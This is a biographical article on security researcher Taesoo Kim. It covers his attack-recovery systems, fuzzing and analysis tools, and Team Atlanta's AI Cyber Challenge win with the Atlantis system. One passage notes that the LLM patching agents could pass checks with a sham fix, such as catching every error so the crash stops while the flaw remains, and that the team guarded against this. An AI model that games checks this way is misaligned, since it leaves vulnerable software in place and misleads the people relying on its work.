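# Taesoo Kim: systems security researcher and leader of Team Atlanta

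## Education and early research on recovering from attacks

Taesoo Kim is a computer scientist who studies the security of operating systems and other low-level software. As of late 2026 he is a vice president at Microsoft, where he leads work on finding software flaws with AI. He is on leave from a professorship at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta, where he directs the Systems Software and Security Lab. Seoul National University also lists him as an invited professor. In August 2025 he led Team Atlanta to first place in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defense research agency DARPA ran.

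Some terms recur throughout his work. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner does not want. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect, such as control of the machine. A patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability.

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. Symbolic execution means analyzing a program with unknowns in place of its inputs, then solving for inputs that reach a chosen point in the code. A cyber reasoning system finds and fixes vulnerabilities without human help. Capture the flag is a hacking contest in which teams score by breaking or defending prepared systems.

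### Training in Korea and at MIT

Kim earned two bachelor's degrees, in computer science and electrical engineering, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in 2009. He later told Georgia Tech that he had originally wanted mostly to write operating systems and other large system software, and that security "was not a popular topic at the time" (*College of Computing's Taesoo Kim Has a Passion For the 'Nitty-Gritty Details'*, 2016).

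Two years of military service, spent almost entirely on systems security, changed his mind. He tracked vulnerabilities in infrastructure and defended against them. The work was secret, so he could not describe most of his security experience when he applied for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He applied to work on machine learning and robotics instead, and switched to security as soon as MIT accepted him.

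At MIT, Kim worked with Frans Kaashoek, Robert Morris and Nickolai Zeldovich, who supervised his thesis. Aiello (2014) noted this in *Taesoo Kim* when Kim moved to Atlanta. Kim received his master's degree in 2011 and his doctorate in 2014.

### Retro: undoing an attack and keeping the rest

Kim's doctoral work started from the assumption that some attackers will get in, however good the defenses. His thesis, *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014), opens with the case of kernel.org, a main distribution site for the Linux operating system. Intruders broke into it in August 2011, and the administrators noticed 17 days later. Kim writes that these skilled professionals then needed more than a month to bring the site back. They had to reinstall every suspect server and restore the last backup from before the attack, losing all data added since.

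Retro is designed to remove the attack without that loss. Kim, Wang and colleagues presented it in the 2010 paper *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* at OSDI, one of the main conferences on operating systems. Retro works in three stages.

The first is recording, which happens while the machine runs normally. A module in the kernel (the core of the operating system) logs programs' system calls, which are requests to the kernel, for instance to read a file or start another program. The file system also takes periodic snapshots of itself, perhaps once a day. Retro uses the log to build an "action history graph", in which files and running programs are the points and recorded actions, such as a program reading a file at a particular moment, are the links. For data that a program read, the log keeps only a short fingerprint, which is enough to tell later whether the data would still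 be the same.

Retro does not detect intrusions, so an administrator must notice the break-in and trace it to its first step, such as the attacker's network connection or a malicious program that a user ran by mistake. To find that step, the administrator can follow the graph's links backward from a symptom.

To start the repair, the administrator reboots the machine and tells Retro which action was the first step of the attack. Retro replaces that step with a harmless one. For example, an unwanted write to a file becomes a write of zero bytes, and a command that launched malware now launches a program that does nothing. For each file that the step changed, Retro restores a version from before the attack, then works forward through the log in time order. It reruns the actions that wrote to a restored file, so that the file regains its legitimate contents. If an action only read from the file,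 Retro reruns it only if it would now read something different from what it read originally. Before rerunning it on the corrected input, Retro rolls back whatever the action changed, and it then repairs anything affected by those changes in the same way. This also removes the attacker's later actions, because the first step made them possible.

In a simplified version of the paper's running example, an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to the password file, which lists the accounts on a Linux machine. The administrator later adds an account for a new user, Alice, who logs in over the network. Restoring a backup would delete both accounts. Retro restores the old password file, cancels Eve's write, and finds that the command that created Alice's account had read the file when it contained Eve's account. Because that input has changed, Retro runs the command again on the clean file,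 which restores Alice's account.

Alice's login is harder to handle because the login program also read the password file, but Retro cannot run the whole program again. The server would have to agree on new encryption keys with Alice's computer, which is not taking part in the repair. Instead, Retro reruns only the small library function that the login program used to look Alice up, which reads the whole file and returns one user's entry. The function returns the same entry as before, so Retro leaves the rest of her session alone.

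Linux gives each account a number, and Alice's number depended on whether Eve's account already existed. On the clean file, the command would have picked a different number, and even in this simple case Retro would have had to re-run Alice's entire session. The researchers therefore added a special rule that tries the original number first. The fix is small, but it suggests how much a system like Retro has to be tailored to the particular programs on the machine.

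Some effects of an attack have already left the machine by the time Retro repairs it. If a user would have seen different text on the screen without the attack, Retro emails the user the difference. If network traffic would have differed, Retro pauses and lets the administrator ignore the change, resend the data or handle it manually.

### Tests, costs and limits

Kim and colleagues tried Retro on ten attacks. Two were real break-ins to a honeypot, a machine that serves as bait, which the team ran for three weeks and set to accept any password for the administrator's account. They chose the two break-ins that had damaged it in the most interesting ways. The team designed two more attacks to be especially hard for Retro. The other six came from the tests of Taser, the best earlier recovery system, which tracks everything an attack may have touched and rolls it back. Taser could roll back hundreds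 or thousands of unrelated files, and when its users told it to ignore some kinds of contact, it missed parts of attacks. All four of Taser's settings failed on two of the six attacks.

Retro recovered from all ten attacks without losing legitimate changes or leaving traces of the attack, but some repairs needed human input. Kim and colleagues count six in the paper's summary that needed none, but the detailed results include only five, because undoing an intruder's change to the administrator's password required one decision about a login. The worst case was an attack that replaced the remote-login program. Every later login had run through the attacker's version, so Retro needed the administrator to redo each session by hand, which Kim and colleagues concede nobody would do on a real system.

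Comparing old and new inputs saved much work in some cases. For the password-change attack, Retro had to repair 1 process, 2 library functions and 4 files, compared with 430, 20 and 274 without the comparison. For the attack on the login program, the comparison saved no work because everything depended on the attacker.

Recording has a price all the time, attack or no attack:

| Workload | Without Retro | With Retro, one processor core | With Retro, two cores |
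|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 295 seconds | 557 seconds | 351 seconds |
| Web server sending small files | 7,260 requests per second | 3,195 | 5,453 |
| HotCRP, a site for submitting conference papers | 20.4 requests per second | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The first two, which are close to the worst case, produced 100 to 150 GB of logs a day. A two-terabyte disk, which cost about $100 in 2010, would hold two weeks of those logs. HotCRP produced about 4 GB a day, so the same disk would hold more than a year of its logs. Undoing a small attack took 0.3 seconds, and 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times larger, so repair time depended mostly on how much the attack had affected.

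Retro's most serious limit is that it depends on the kernel being secure. An attacker who takes over the kernel can tamper with the log, and researchers regularly find vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Such an attacker could also read passwords and keys that the machine would never have stored without the log. Retro can undo changes only as far back as the oldest log still on the disk, and only on a single machine. By 2014 Kim also thought that Retro changed the system too aggressively during a repair, and that this was blocking its adoption. He proposed showing users the recovery plan as a script they could edit, and letting them merge the repaired state into the live system only when satisfied.

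### From one machine to web applications

Retro suited a server or workstation on which the kernel could observe nearly all the relevant activity. Web applications did not meet this condition, because much of their activity takes place in users' browsers and a shared database. In 2011, Chandra, Kim and colleagues extended the method to web applications with a system named Warp, described in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*. Warp also removed the need to trace an attack to its source. Once developers publish a patch, Warp re-runs old requests on the patched code and treats those that behave differently as possible attacks whose effects it must undo. It rolls back only the affected rows of the database, so the site can stay up, and it replays users' typing and clicks in a copy of their browser. Warp recovered from six attacks on the wiki software MediaWiki and reduced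 throughput by 24–27%.

But re-running everything can be slow. If a patch changes code that every request uses, checking several months of traffic takes several months. Poirot, from 2012, only detects attacks, but does so much faster. *Efficient patch-based auditing for web application vulnerabilities*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes how it skips requests that never reached the patched code, runs the old and new versions side by side only where they differ, and reuses results from one request to the next. It checked requests 12 to 51 times faster than the server had originally handled them, even for patches to code that every request runs.

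The motivating case for Poirot was a vulnerability at GitHub, the site where programmers share code, that let any user overwrite another user's login key. The patch was one line long, but GitHub had no good way to find out who had used the flaw, so it disabled all such keys and made users confirm them again. Poirot works less well when a patch also changes what the program normally does, because harmless requests then look suspicious.

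*Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) dealt with attacks that spread between web services. It introduced Aire, which coordinates repair among services that call one another and recovered from four realistic attacks. Repair cannot take back stolen data, so *Identifying information disclosure in web applications with retroactive auditing*, by Chen, Kim and colleagues, presented Rail, which identifies exactly what leaked by re-running the corrected application and checking which data it should have shown.

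Matos, Pardal and Correia later objected in *Sanare* that existing recovery systems require changes to an application's source code. Warp, however, ran MediaWiki unmodified. Rail does require changes, but Chen and colleagues had to change fewer than 25 lines for each of three applications.

### Nerati and the move to Georgia Tech

While still a graduate student, Kim founded a company called Nerati with colleagues. His thesis work became its foundation, according to Georgia Tech. The university's 2016 profile describes an unnamed startup from his MIT years that is almost certainly Nerati. The startup raised $2 million in initial funding and moved to San Francisco, where a bigger company acquired it. Kim gave up what Georgia Tech described as enormous financial opportunities and returned to MIT for the last two years of his doctorate, which would put the decision around 2012. "When you start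 something, you want to finish," he said later. He wrote in his thesis acknowledgments that he had wanted to be a scientist since childhood.

After his doctorate, he could still have returned to the company in California, but he instead joined Georgia Tech as an assistant professor in August 2014.

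## The Georgia Tech lab: research, hacking contests and honors

Kim became an associate professor in August 2019 and a full professor in April 2022, according to Seoul National University. His main appointment at Georgia Tech is in the School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, and he also belongs to the School of Computer Science. The Systems Software and Security Lab (SSLab) is also called GTS3 in Georgia Tech's official biography of him. He teaches operating system design and exploit writing, including exploits for smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain.

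At MIT he had worked mainly on recovering from attacks. Three prize-winning projects from his Georgia Tech lab, CAVER, QSYM and Rudra, look for vulnerabilities before an attacker can use them. Doctoral students were lead authors on all three, and Kim was a co-author.

### CAVER: unsafe conversions in C++

Browsers such as Chrome and Firefox are written largely in C++, which organizes data into objects of different classes. A general class, such as "element of a web page", can have more specific subclasses, such as "image". Programs often handle an object as a general element and later treat it as an image, which is safe only if the object really is an image.

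C++ has a type conversion that checks this while the program runs, but it is about 90 times slower on average than the usual kind. Starting Chrome involves more than 150,000 conversions, so its developers ban the slow kind. *Type Casting Verification* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2015) describes how attackers exploited the missing check to take over Chrome at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2013. They made the browser treat a 96-byte object, which represented an unknown page element, as a 160-byte image object. The browser then accessed memory beyond the end of the real object, which let the attackers alter the object next to it and take control.

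CAVER adds the missing checks when a developer compiles a program with one extra option. For each class, it builds a table of the types its objects can safely be converted to. When the program creates an object, CAVER records its address and the matching table. Before each risky conversion, it looks up the object and checks that the new type is in the table.

UBSan, an existing tool from Google, relied on type information that only some C++ objects carry. It crashed on others unless developers listed exceptions by hand. Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, needed exceptions for 250 classes, and UBSan could not run Firefox. CAVER keeps its records outside the objects, so it works on objects with or without that information and needs no exceptions.

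Lee and colleagues ran the browsers' ordinary tests with CAVER switched on and found 11 new vulnerabilities. Two were in Firefox, and its developer, Mozilla, rated both high-severity. The other nine were in a standard C++ library, whose developers fixed them without rating their severity. Lee and colleagues wrote that the impact of these nine was hard to judge because it depends on the program using the library. Georgia Tech nonetheless announced all 11 as browser flaws.

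In browser benchmarks, CAVER slowed Chromium by 7.6% on average but Firefox by 64.6%, because Firefox creates far more short-lived objects that CAVER has to track. It also more than doubled Chromium's memory use. Developers can tolerate this overhead during testing, which was CAVER's main purpose, but Firefox users would hardly accept it in everyday browsing.

The work won the 2015 Internet Defense Prize, which Facebook awards with USENIX, an association that runs computer systems conferences. Facebook (2016) had doubled the prize to $100,000 that year. The students Byoungyoung Lee and Chengyu Song and the professors Kim and Wenke Lee received the money to continue the research.

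### QSYM: making concolic execution fast enough

Fuzzing is fast, but its random changes to an input rarely satisfy exact conditions. They soon produce a number greater than zero, but if the program requires one particular four-byte value, a random guess succeeds about once in four billion tries.

Concolic execution, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", can handle such conditions. The tool runs the program on a concrete input and tracks how the program's values depend on the input's bytes. At each branch, it records the condition the input met. To explore the other branch, it reverses that condition, keeps the earlier ones, and uses a constraint solver (software that finds values satisfying a set of formulas) to compute an input that meets them all.

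Hybrid fuzzing runs a fuzzer and a concolic executor together. The fuzzer explores the code that is easy to reach, and the concolic executor finds inputs that satisfy the conditions the fuzzer can't get past. This approach had worked in a tool named Driller on the small programs of the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA's earlier contest for cyber reasoning systems. On larger, real programs, the concolic executor was too slow or failed.

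Researchers generally blamed slow performance on the huge number of possible paths and the difficulty of solving the formulas. In *QSYM*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2018) timed two widely used tools on tasks that involved neither problem. One was still around 3,000 times slower than running the program normally, and the other was more than 321,000 times slower.

The main cause was the way the tools imitated the processor. They first translated its instructions into a simpler intermediate language. This saved their developers a lot of work, because an Intel processor has 1,795 instructions and one such language has only 62. But translation was slow, so the tools translated and stored code in blocks, and they imitated a whole block if anything in it depended on the input. In four popular programs, only 30% of the instructions in those blocks needed imitating.

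QSYM drops the intermediate language and runs the program directly on the processor. It adds symbolic execution only for individual instructions that handle input-dependent data. Yun and colleagues estimate that it executes about a fifth as many instructions symbolically as Driller does.

This makes QSYM fast enough to rerun the program for every new input, whereas Driller saved snapshots of the program and returned to them. Because QSYM doesn't use snapshots, it can also run the program on the real operating system. Driller had to imitate the operating system, and the software it was built on supported only 22 of the 337 system calls in one version of Linux.

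QSYM also accepts answers that may be wrong. Yun and colleagues illustrate this with *file*, a utility that identifies file types. It checks whether a character is ordinary text, and later whether it is the special character that opens a Linux program file. Suppose that the current input starts with the letter A. The two checks then produce these conditions for the character *c*, written in hexadecimal:

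- text check, which the input passed: 20 ≤ *c* < 7f
- program-file check, which QSYM wants to pass: *c* = 7f

No character meets both conditions, so a strict tool stops, even if the program would have reached the later check anyway. QSYM instead solves only the last condition and passes the result to the fuzzer, which runs it and discards it if it reaches no new code. Yun and colleagues call this optimistic solving, and it makes sense only because checking a guess takes so little computing time.

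Repetitive code causes a different problem. Decompression, for example, runs the same instructions repeatedly and produces formulas too complex for any solver. QSYM counts how often each block of code runs and records new conditions only when the count is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). To avoid discarding too much, it counts runs in groups and keeps separate counts for calls from different parts of the program. On four real programs, this cut the running time from 94 to 64 minutes, and QSYM reached slightly more new code.

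### How well QSYM worked

Yun and colleagues first compared QSYM with Driller on 126 Cyber Grand Challenge programs. Their score for each program amounts to

*d* = (*q* − *r*) / (*q* + *r*)

where *q* is the number of code paths that only QSYM found and *r* the number that only Driller found. After five minutes, QSYM was ahead on 104 programs and Driller on 18. On 37 programs the score was 1, meaning that QSYM had found everything Driller had and more. Giving Driller 30 minutes barely helped, as QSYM's five-minute run was still ahead on 98. Driller did better when many conditions lay close together near the start of a program, where its snapshots saved time.

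A second test used four Linux utilities in which other researchers had planted 2,265 hard-to-find bugs. QSYM found nearly 1,370 of them, about 14 times as many as VUzzer, a leading fuzzer. Most of the difference came from one utility, in which QSYM found 1,238 bugs and VUzzer found 50. In another, QSYM found 28 and VUzzer found 27.

QSYM found 13 previously unknown bugs in eight real programs, including the video software ffmpeg, although other fuzzers, including Google's OSS-Fuzz service, had already tested them. OSS-Fuzz generated ten trillion inputs a day, while QSYM ran for three hours on one workstation.

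One of the bugs was in *file*. A programmer had written "or" instead of "and" in a length check, so the check always passed. To reach the bug, QSYM had to construct a valid Linux program file containing a particular section, although none of its starting files was of that type.

Finding some of the 13 bugs did not require QSYM, however. Other people found the one in *file* at about the same time, using a tool that examines code without running it. They also found one in the network tool tcpdump, and ordinary fuzzing could find that bug too, but more slowly.

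QSYM worked only on programs for 64-bit Intel-type processors, could not analyze calculations with decimal fractions (floating-point numbers), and still depended on the solver. The QSYM paper won a distinguished paper award at the 2018 USENIX Security conference. Years later, Atlantis combined symbolic execution and fuzzing with other code analysis and language models, according to the Systems Software & Security Lab's *Publications*.

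### Rudra: memory errors across the Rust ecosystem

Rust is a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C and C++. Its compiler checks which parts of a program may use each piece of memory, and for how long. Some low-level code, such as code that controls hardware directly, cannot follow these rules, so programmers can mark it as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves. About 25–30% of Rust packages contain unsafe code, and one mistake in it can undo the compiler's memory-safety guarantee for a whole program.

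Bae, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *RUDRA*, identified three common mistakes:

- Unsafe code sometimes leaves data in an inconsistent state for a moment. If the program hits a fatal error just then, Rust's automatic cleanup can free the same memory twice.
- Unsafe code sometimes trusts code that its caller supplies. A function in Rust's standard library that joins pieces of text asked for each piece twice, first to measure it and then to copy it. If the pieces were shorter the second time, the result could include uninitialized memory.
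- Programmers sometimes declare that a type of data is safe to share between threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) when it is not.

To find the first two mistakes, Rudra looks for functions that create a risky value and then call code that only the caller can supply. It assumes the worst about that code, which is justified because Rust requires any function not marked unsafe to be safe with every valid input. For threads, Rudra works out from a type's functions which conditions the programmer's declaration should include, and reports any that are missing.

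These shortcuts make Rudra fast. It needed about 18 milliseconds per package on average, plus 34 seconds for compiling, and went through the 43,000 packages in Rust's public registry in 6.5 hours. It could not analyze about a fifth of them, mostly because they did not compile. In the rest, it found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, including two in the standard library and one in the Rust compiler. These bugs led to 112 official security advisories, just over half of all advisories for memory-safety bugs in Rust packages since 2016.

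In Georgia Tech's *New Bugs Identified in Popular Programming Language*, Kim said that Rudra produced few false positives. But about half of its reports were false alarms even at its strictest setting, and about three-quarters or more were at its loosest. This was manageable because there were few reports to check. The loosest setting produced 2,390 for the whole registry, and the researchers checked about 150 per person-hour, or about 16 hours of work in total.

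Bae and colleagues took six packages that came with their own fuzzers and ran those fuzzers for 24 hours, but the fuzzers found none of the eight bugs that Rudra had found in those packages. Some fuzzers never tested the faulty functions, and others tested them with only one version of the caller's code, when the bug appeared only with a different version.

The team later added two of Rudra's checks to Clippy, the official tool that warns Rust programmers about likely mistakes. Rudra also won the Distinguished Artifact Award, which is for the software and data behind a paper, at the 2021 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles (SOSP). Reviewers had reproduced the paper's results, according to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*.

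### Other honors

Georgia Tech's profile of Kim separates his own awards from those for papers he co-wrote. Besides the prizes for CAVER, QSYM and Rudra, it lists:

- **Kim's own awards:** a CAREER award for early-career researchers from the US National Science Foundation (2018), an early-career award from VMware (2018), research awards from Microsoft (2016), Mozilla (2017) and Google (2019), and two scholarships from his student years.
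- **Awards for co-authored papers:** best student paper at the EuroSys conference (2017) and a second award for QSYM (2023).

The profile counts the Internet Defense Prize as Kim's own, although he shared it with three colleagues.

### Hacking contests

Members of the lab also competed in hacking contests. Most of the results below come from the news log of the Systems Software & Security Lab, which often omits the participants' names. When Kim says in interviews that "we" won something, he often means the lab or a wider team.

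| Contest | Result | Who took part, as far as the sources say |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON capture the flag, 2015 | Team DEFKOR won a black badge, the conference's top prize | Two lab members, Yeongjin Jang and Insu Yun |
| DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge | Team Disekt qualified in July 2015 and became a finalist | Kim himself, according to Georgia Tech, and members of his group |
| DEF CON capture the flag, 2018 | Team DEFKOR00T won | No names |
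| Pwn2Own, 2020 | $70,000 for an attack on Apple's Safari browser that also gained control of the kernel | "Our team", with no names |

Jang and Yun were also co-authors of QSYM, so the hackers and the researchers were partly the same people.

The Cyber Grand Challenge was the contest closest to the group's later work. In it, cyber reasoning systems competed to exploit and patch vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Members of Kim's group worked on the parts of Disekt's system, Crspy, that found bugs and generated exploits.

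In 2024, Team Atlanta wrote that the scoring rules had strongly influenced who did well. A system lost points when a rival exploited one of its programs, but it could also lose points for a patch that slowed the program down or made it unavailable. Exploits proved much harder to produce than patches, so leaving a bug alone was often safer. Higher-scoring systems tended to prioritize keeping their programs available over fixing bugs.

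A system could patch a program successfully without identifying the vulnerability, because adding the same protective check to every function blocked certain exploits wherever the bug was. The organizers tried to discourage this by penalizing large changes and slowdowns, which made patching even riskier.

After this experience, the group paid close attention to scoring. When DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023, they tried to predict what its rules would reward before deciding what to build.

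## Samsung Research, Team Atlanta and the AI Cyber Challenge

During a sabbatical from Georgia Tech, Kim started a second job as a vice president at Samsung Research, the electronics company's research division. He held the post by May 2022, when his speaker biography for the Black Hat Asia conference listed it. He kept it well beyond the sabbatical, and Samsung still gave him the title in August 2025.

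At Samsung, Kim led the development of an operating system for a secure element, a chip that keeps secrets such as encryption keys apart from the rest of a device. In *From research to reality*, a Microsoft interview, he describes work on integrated SIM cards for Galaxy devices, probably the same project. His team wrote the software in Rust instead of C, and his lab's work on Rudra also concerned Rust.

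### How Team Atlanta came together

In August 2023, DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for cyber reasoning systems that use AI, especially large language models, to find and fix vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. The US health research agency ARPA-H joined in March 2024 to make sure the contest covered software used in health care, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

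Team Atlanta began preparing in October 2023 as a group of friends that included Kim's lab and the security company Zellic. Zellic left in early 2024 to enter a separate track for small businesses, which came with $1 million in support and for which neither Georgia Tech nor Samsung was eligible. The remaining members came from Georgia Tech and its research institute, Samsung Research and its American branch, KAIST, and the Pohang University of Science and Technology (POSTECH). Insu Yun, QSYM's first author, was by then a professor at KAIST and brought his research group.

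Kim's two employers described Team Atlanta differently. Samsung (2024) wrote that it had formed the team, with more than 30 researchers, while Georgia Tech (2025) presented it as a group of the university's students, faculty and alumni. In Georgia Tech's *All In for AI Cyber Challenge Finals in Las Vegas*, Kim said, "Everyone is originally from Georgia Tech in one way or another." Both employers named him in their announcements of the victory. Samsung called him the team's leader, as does the team's own website.

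Kim directed the work and is not credited in the announcements with building any particular part of the system. He had the team put winning ahead of publishing for two years, which was a sacrifice for an academic group. He is the first of 46 authors on the technical report that followed.

### Why proof is harder than suspicion

The contest required a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that triggers the vulnerability. The organizers supplied fuzzing harnesses, small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. A PoV had to make that code fail, for example by crashing, when run through one of these harnesses.

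Team Atlanta illustrated the difficulty with a Linux kernel vulnerability that the organizers had used as an example. When the kernel received a message containing an encryption key, it reserved memory according to one length in the message, then copied the key according to another. The sender controlled both lengths, and the kernel never checked that they matched. A researcher had found the mistake by searching the source code for a suspicious kind of memory request.

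To trigger it, however, an attacker first has to set up the right networking protocol, then build a message that the kernel accepts, with a key length that makes the kernel write past the end of the reserved memory. In a large program, suspicious code may also be impossible to reach from any input. Kim argued on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that people underestimate the difference between suspicious code and a bug that can be triggered, and that developers ignore security tools because of their many false alarms. A fuzzer avoids false alarms because it finds a bug by running an input that triggers it.

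In the final, a system could score points in four ways:

- **PoV:** 1 to 2 points.
- **Patch:** 3 to 6 points for a fix that removed the vulnerability and preserved the program's normal behavior.
- **Assessment:** 0.5 to 1 point for judging whether a warning from another analysis tool was correct.
- **Bundle:** up to 7 points for correctly linking the findings about one vulnerability, and a loss of up to 7 for a wrong link.

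For the first three, points fell by up to half as the deadline approached.

### Two accounts of the turn to AI

In an August 2024 post, written a week after the semifinal, Team Atlanta said it had expected AIxCC to reward heavy use of language models. It planned to have the models examine source code directly, and to train its own on past bugs and fixes. Within four or five months it had a system named Skynet, which did "surprisingly well" on the team's own tests. Then the organizers made clear that a proof of vulnerability (PoV) meant an input that triggers the bug, and the team switched to fuzzing. By June 2024 the official harness formats had made many of its language-model components unnecessary.

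Kim gave a different account after the 2025 final. "We started this competition as AI skeptics," he told Georgia Tech in August 2025. On the podcast he said that the team had tested every available language model at the start, found them all unusable, and decided to show what traditional techniques could do. He said the team changed its mind around the semifinal. It had been replacing the names in source code with meaningless words, which completely confused earlier models. Newer models understood the altered code, even though the team had written it for the test, so no model could have seen it before.

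The accounts agree that fuzzing dominated before the semifinal and that language models became much more important afterward, but they differ about the beginning. The team could have doubted the models and still planned to use them, because it was trying to predict the rules. But Skynet's good results are hard to reconcile with the claim that every model was unusable. The 2024 post was written closer to the events and is more detailed, so it is probably the better guide to the first months. Kim's later version leaves out the early enthusiasm, which makes the change of mind look more dramatic.

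The semifinal system also combined traditional tools with large language models (LLMs). In August 2024 it found and patched a previously unknown bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, which Team Atlanta credited to an "LLM-Based System" in its own headline. Samsung (2025) says that no other semifinalist found a vulnerability that the organizers had not planted. The team also earned five badges for being first to find a bug and one for a patch. It had spent most of its effort on the Linux kernel, where no team's system worked properly. It was one of seven teams out of 42 to reach the final, and it received $2 million.

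### How Atlantis worked

The system that Team Atlanta entered in the final, Atlantis, contained three bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible. If one failed, the others could continue. Team Atlanta deliberately built them on different principles:

- **Atlantis-C** inserted a lot of extra code into C programs when compiling them, so that its fuzzers could observe the programs closely. This was powerful but could break the build. It used language models sparingly, mainly to write and vary inputs.
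- **Atlantis-Java** concentrated on calls that are dangerous in Java programs, such as those that run a database command, and looked for inputs that reached them.
- **Atlantis-Multilang** handled both languages. It avoided changing how programs were built and made heavy use of language models.

Each system ran several techniques side by side. All three used fuzzers, and Atlantis-Java and Atlantis-Multilang also used concolic execution, which QSYM had made faster. A manager program re-ran every PoV, removed duplicates by comparing where the programs had crashed, and sent new ones for patching.

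Team Atlanta distinguished three degrees of reliance on language models. In the first, a model helps a conventional tool. For instance, symbolic execution gets stuck when a program scrambles text with a hash function, because solvers cannot reverse the scrambling. Kim explained that a model can recognize such a function and suggest replacing it with one that returns the text unchanged, so the analysis can continue.

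In the second, other tools use the model's guess as a hint. For example, the model might infer a program's input format from the harness, and the fuzzer then generates inputs in that format. A wrong guess wastes computing time but cannot produce a false finding. In the third, the model explores the code on its own and writes inputs meant to trigger a particular bug.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, credit Atlantis-Multilang with 84 of the 118 PoVs (71%) that passed verification in the final. The logs are incomplete, and some of these PoVs later turned out to be duplicates or invalid, but the figures still suggest that Atlantis-Multilang, the cautious system with the most language models, produced most of the team's PoVs.

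For patching, Atlantis used an ensemble of agents, programs in which a language model takes a series of steps and uses tools. They included five agents designed by the team and two existing open-source coding agents. The team found it easier to build several specialized agents than one that was good at everything. A language model can give different answers to the same request, which is useful if the answers can be checked. Atlantis checked each proposed patch by rebuilding the program with it, re-running the PoV and running the project's tests, which could take more than ten minutes per patch.

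A patch can pass these checks and still be wrong. For example, an agent could wrap a whole Java program in code that catches every error, which would stop the crash but leave the flaw in place. The team tried to keep its agents from taking such shortcuts.

Ordinary programming mistakes remained a danger. Atlantis had a rule against patching fuzzing harnesses, which it recognized by the word "fuzz" in a file's path. During the last test, hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organizers had added the prefix "ossfuzz" to every project's name, which would have prevented Atlantis from patching anything. None of the projects in the final had that prefix.

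Team Atlanta used language models far more during development than in the final. Kim told Microsoft that the team had used more than 100 billion tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) on one OpenAI model during the two years. In the final, Atlantis used fewer than 5 billion across all its models.

### The 2025 final

The scored round began in late June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours, with no human help allowed. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems received 48 scored tasks based on 24 open-source projects in C and Java. In a third of the tasks, a vulnerability could be anywhere in the project, and in the rest it had to come from a recent change.

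Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, teams found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA first reported 70 planted vulnerabilities in the final and later corrected the number to 63, but the technical report on Atlantis still uses 70.

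DARPA announced Team Atlanta's victory on August 8, 2025. The team won $4 million. The prize money for the whole competition was $29.5 million, which some articles mistakenly give as the team's winnings.

| Team | Score | Vulnerabilities found | Correct patches, of those submitted | Points from bundles | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | 136.2 | $103,300 |
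| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | 65.1 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | 49.8 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | 26.4 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | 25.3 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | 11.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 3.2 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta scored 37 points fewer than the second and third teams combined, though it wrote that it had scored about as much. It spent the most, and both Trail of Bits and Theori scored more points per dollar.

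The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later counted 25 in *SoK*, with 12 patched. Team Atlanta credits Atlantis with six, but that number includes the SQLite bug from the semifinal.

### Why cautious patching paid

Atlantis could write patches without a PoV, but the team decided after much debate not to submit any. Theori did submit such patches, and three were correct. The rules discouraged this kind of risk by multiplying a team's points on each task by

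1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were correct. Team Atlanta illustrated the effect with the overall accuracy of the two teams:

- Team Atlanta, *r* = 0.9127: 1 − 0.0873⁴ = 0.9999
- Theori, *r* = 0.4444: 1 − 0.5556⁴ = 0.9047

The team's post gives 0.9044 for Theori, which is a small arithmetic error. The fourth power makes the rule forgiving. A team could be wrong more than half the time and lose less than 10% of its points, and a team wrong about 9% of the time would lose almost nothing.

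Because the organizers applied the multiplier to each task separately, the actual losses were slightly different. Theori lost 16.3 points and Team Atlanta lost 0.4. Without these penalties, Theori would have finished second, with 227 points to Trail of Bits' 220, and Team Atlanta would still have won easily.

Accurate patches helped the team more through bundles than through the multiplier. A correct bundle could earn more points than the patch itself, but a bad patch could make the bundle lose points. Bad patches caused seven of the eight incorrect bundles across all teams. Team Atlanta got 35 of its 36 bundles right and scored 86 more bundle points than Theori, more than five times what Theori lost through the multiplier.

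### Testing the team's explanation

Team Atlanta gave most of the credit to robust engineering, traditional program analysis, ensembles and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues examined the code and results of all seven finalists, so readers can check some of these claims. Kim initiated, directed and co-authored the study, and a gift from Team Atlanta partly funded it. But its authors also include the contest's organizers and members of two rival teams, and the scores come from the organizers' records.

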